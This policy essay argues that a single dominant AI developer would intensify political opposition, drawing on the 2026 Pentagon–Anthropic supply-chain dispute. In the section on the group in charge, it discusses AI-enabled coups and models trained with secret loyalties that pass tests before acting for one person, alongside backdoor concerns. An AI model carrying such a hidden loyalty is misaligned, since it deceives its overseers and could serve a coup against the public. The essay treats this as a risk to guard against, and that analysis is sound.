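In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to cut Anthropic off from the department's work and that of its contractors. The most detailed account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts.

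American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The contracts prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these terms. For a long time, nobody in the government seemed to mind the limits. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance while they were in force, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

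That autumn the Pentagon demanded access to Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Officials objected to a private company having a say in how the military fights. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. If he is right, the objection is understandable, because soldiers in battle cannot wait for a supplier's permission.

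On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and that none of them would ever hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

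Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting. She also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. But she agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

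The federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on the other law, upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. He did not doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the law depended on what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

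The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic cannot change a model the Pentagon is already using, but it trains each replacement and could train the next one to refuse more requests.

By early December the case was still open. The Pentagon could keep removing Claude and stop its contractors from using it in defence work, but other agencies could use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

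Meanwhile, the government kept working with Anthropic. The National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. On 3 December, White House officials met Anthropic and the other companies that signed the September accord, and they agreed on dates for the companies' internal controls and outside audits (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

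Competition gave both sides alternatives in the dispute. The Pentagon could replace Claude, and Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September it expected to move all its classified work to other suppliers within weeks. Anthropic could refuse, and the military would still have AI. If Anthropic had been the only developer, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms, do without, or use force. Hegseth threatened to use force even when he had other suppliers, and would presumably have been quicker to use it without them.

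The government also had leverage because Anthropic's customers could leave. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the measures, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its government work. Anthropic feared that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A sole developer would have little reason to fear such losses, since its customers would have no competitor to switch to. The government would be left with more forceful methods, such as seizing the company, which Forethought expects it to do anyway.

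The limits only partly explain the dispute. According to principles OpenAI published in July, its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, so the two companies' terms may differ in practice. But Hegseth and Trump also cared about who would have the final say, which would be an issue with any developer the military depended on. Concentration would therefore make this opposition considerably worse, although it did not cause it.

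### Within the group in charge

If the government took control of the only project, the people running it would still argue over who has final authority. Schmitt's theory implies that they would have more to fight over than anyone ever has. AI could also make it easier for one of them to win.

People who try to seize power usually need the help of many others. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers hung back, enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down, and martial law ended within hours. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse. A leader would then need help only from the few people who controlled the AI.

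In an earlier note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson explain why a single project would add to the danger. One reason is that it could keep its best systems to itself, whereas a company with rivals has to sell its best systems or lose customers to them. A group inside the project might then have AI that nobody else could match or even examine.

They also worry about secret loyalties. Someone who helps train an AI might make it serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. It could pass its tests and spread through the government and the army before acting for that person. Experts at other laboratories would have the skill to find such a loyalty and a commercial motive to expose it. If five laboratories worked independently and each had a 20 per cent chance of finding it, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. The real advantage would be smaller, because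 laboratories use similar methods and might miss the same things, and outsiders would first need access to the model.

The Pentagon raised a version of this worry about Claude when Michael wrote that it was a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so the worry was a poor reason to single out Anthropic. But it is a fair concern about any model whose owner somebody has reason to distrust.

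Finally, Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to work more closely with the government than several projects would, partly because several would have to share one president's attention. This closer relationship would give the project access to the government's resources and make the government somewhat less independent of it. A would-be dictator would then have fewer separate institutions to win over or defeat.

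The Anthropic case shows why such independent institutions matter. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, though their employers compete with it. If there were only one developer, everyone with their knowledge would probably work for it or for the government it was fighting.

Power might also change the people who hold it. Some people who worry about a single AGI project compare it to Tolkien's One Ring, which corrupts even those who want to use it for good. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who would object if they didn't. Someone with enough power no longer needs those others and may stop hearing from them. Such a position also attracts people who want power for its own sake, and they may push out well-meaning founders.

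On this view, a project that never harmed anyone might still be objectionable because everyone else would live at its mercy, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. An international coalition would be better than one company or country, but only if citizens had really agreed to it. They might not have time to agree if AI improved very quickly.

The safeguards proposed for a single project are mostly meant to recreate what competition would have provided. Many companies could adapt the project's models and sell access to them. The law could require the project to publish what its systems can do, and forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and outsiders to check it for secret loyalties. Hadshar and Davidson object that a project would follow most such rules only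 as long as it chose to. Once it is strong enough, it may suffer nothing for ignoring its own charter, whereas a company that stops competing goes bankrupt.

AI that refuses to help with a coup is a promising safeguard because it could work even if everyone involved supported the plot. But the refusal is also a restriction that a developer builds into a model the government has paid for. Katsas accepted restrictions of that kind as a reason to fear that Claude might fail in military work. He was not considering coups, and a government could write such refusals into its contracts. Still, the dispute suggests that officials may see a safeguard against tyranny as a private company's veto, and both descriptions are partly true.

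Ruling groups have always fought among themselves. Concentrating AI in one developer would raise the stakes of these struggles and remove many of the people who could stop the winner. This danger is a stronger reason to keep several developers than the Pentagon dispute, where the government at least answers to voters and courts.

### Countries with access and countries without

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, a programme to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, such as finding flaws in important software so their owners can repair them. Anthropic briefed senior American officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access.

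Anthropic had a good reason for this, because a model that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. But the countries left out cannot search their own hospital and power station software for flaws, and they may become easier to attack when others repair theirs. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed, then look for anyone who has been slow to update. A developer can therefore create a grievance abroad even when it is trying to be responsible.

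In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks that if a few firms controlled much of the world's cognitive work, they could cause the equivalent of a national strike in a country by cutting off its access. An ordinary strike stops one industry, but if a country's banks, factories and ministries all ran on the same models, a developer could stop most of them on the same day without an army. Carvalho presents this as part of an unlikely worst case. He also says the threat depends on how hard it is to catch up with the best models, so it would be much weaker if a second supplier were only a few months behind.

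Competition gives developers a reason to serve more countries. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to provide less access to advanced AI than several would, because no rival could take its customers. Forethought's draft treaty is meant to replace this incentive with promises of access for countries in good standing, but someone would still have to decide which countries qualified.

Governments have begun to protect themselves in two ways. One is to secure access to a leading developer's models. OpenAI names Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among its partners in cyber defence. The other is to build their own models. In April 2025, India chose a start-up, Sarvam, to build a national model. South Korea picked five teams for a similar project that August, and Swiss universities released an open model called Apertus in September.

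All three projects began before Mythos existed, so restricted access to Mythos cannot explain them. Governments also wanted a domestic industry and models that worked well in their own languages. None of the projects was close to the American frontier, and a model that answers questions in Korean or Romansh is no substitute for one that finds software flaws better than human experts. But the projects do show that governments will pay for some independence before anyone has cut them off. South Korea is on both lists. European governments did something similar when they kept using GPS while building their own system.

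The Pentagon dispute gave foreign governments another reason to hedge against relying on an American developer. Within a few hours, the American president and defence secretary ordered agencies to drop one of the country's leading developers and told contractors to shun it. They had also considered forcing the company to provide its models on their terms. A country that relies on an American developer therefore has to trust both the developer and whoever is in charge in Washington.

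Concentration would cause more of this opposition than any of the other factors. An excluded government can now turn to another supplier, but if there were only one developer, the exclusion could last for as long as the developer wanted. Most excluded countries would probably complain, bargain and fund laboratories. Their opposition would become enmity only if some of them thought the exclusion threatened their survival and could fight over it, which is more likely for a nuclear power like China than for Switzerland.

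### The developer and the public

Many people already dislike AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. But people tend to expect the harm to fall on others. Carvalho cites a July 2023 Pew report in which 62 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28 per cent expected it to affect their own jobs. Carvalho thinks wishful thinking better explains this gap, though both expectations could be right, since a technology can change the workforce without affecting most jobs. If Carvalho is right, many people who are now uneasy may become angry when the effects reach them.

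The best-documented protests are about data centres. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The company behind it then looked for a way to build without the city. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, estimated in 2025 that local opposition had blocked or delayed American projects worth $64 billion, though other problems, such as power shortages, might have held up some of them anyway.

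All of this opposition is ordinary politics rather than enmity. The people of Tucson went to meetings, made speeches and won a vote, and the company looked elsewhere. Even a campaign to close every data centre in the country would be ordinary politics as long as nobody was prepared to kill for it. Mouffe's theory suggests that outlets such as meetings and votes help keep opposition from becoming enmity. A national project might remove these outlets, for example by declaring its data centres vital to national security and overruling any town that refused one. Residents would then have the same complaint but no accepted way to act on it.

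Having one developer would make little difference to most of these complaints. A data centre uses the same amount of water whoever owns it, though a single developer might build fewer of them than several competitors repeating each other's training runs. AI could also replace workers without a monopoly. Several companies might even do it faster, because they would compete to sell the cheapest substitute for workers such as accountants.

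Carvalho's deeper worry is that the people in charge may no longer need everyone else. Throughout history, he argues, owners of capital have depended on workers, and countries have depended on their populations for production and military strength, which gave ordinary people bargaining power. The industrial revolution caused enough upheaval that governments feared socialist revolutions, and they responded with pensions, unemployment insurance and public schools. If AI and robots can do the work and the fighting, the workers they replace could no longer exert pressure by striking, and the rich and powerful would have less reason to keep paying for these programs.

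Carvalho says that this danger, unlike the power to cut off whole countries, does not depend on leading companies being protected from competitors. Workers are no better off if several firms own all the robots than if one does. But competition might still help them as citizens, because companies that disagree can support different politicians and expose each other's misconduct. A single developer could use its AI to persuade voters and watch organisers without facing an opponent of similar ability.

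Concentration, then, would mostly leave public opposition over jobs and data centres in place. It would intensify opposition over control but make that opposition less likely to succeed.

### Whether a country divides when it loses its rival

Even if a dominant developer ended the contest with China, it might make America's own divisions worse. People have long argued that a shared enemy gives a group reason to overlook its differences, and some commentators blame the bitterness of American politics since the 1990s on the end of the Soviet threat.

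Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, tested the idea in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021). She identified two ways a threat might bring Americans together. It might give politicians of both parties the same information about a dangerous country, so that they agree on what to do. Or it might make people think of themselves as Americans first and as Democrats or Republicans second.

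She carried out three studies. In the first, she used computers to analyse speeches in Congress and test whether the parties talked about foreign adversaries in more similar ways when the threat was greater. In the second, she used opinion polls to check whether threats made each party's supporters dislike the other side less. The third was an experiment in which she made the threat from China more prominent for some respondents and compared their answers with other respondents' answers.

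Myrick found that external threats explained little of either the disagreement over foreign policy or the hostility between the parties' supporters. People's reactions depended mostly on existing domestic politics. In a divided country, each party tends to interpret a new threat through the disputes it already has with the other.

This weakens the prediction that Americans would turn on each other once China stopped competing. If the rivalry does little to unite them, they would lose little unity when it ended. But the study does not rule the prediction out. A survey experiment can make China seem more threatening for a few minutes, but it can't test what would happen if a dominant developer removed the threat for good. Myrick also studied party politics in one country, and her results may not apply to the small group in charge of an AI project. Fear of China might be the main reason the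 members of such a group work together, especially if they joined to beat China.

The Pentagon dispute fits Myrick's finding better than it fits the idea of a unifying threat. American forces were fighting in Iran, and both Anthropic and the government said they wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. They fell out anyway, and each side used national security as an argument against the other. In April the appeals court in Washington cited the "active military conflict" as a reason not to suspend the designation during the case.
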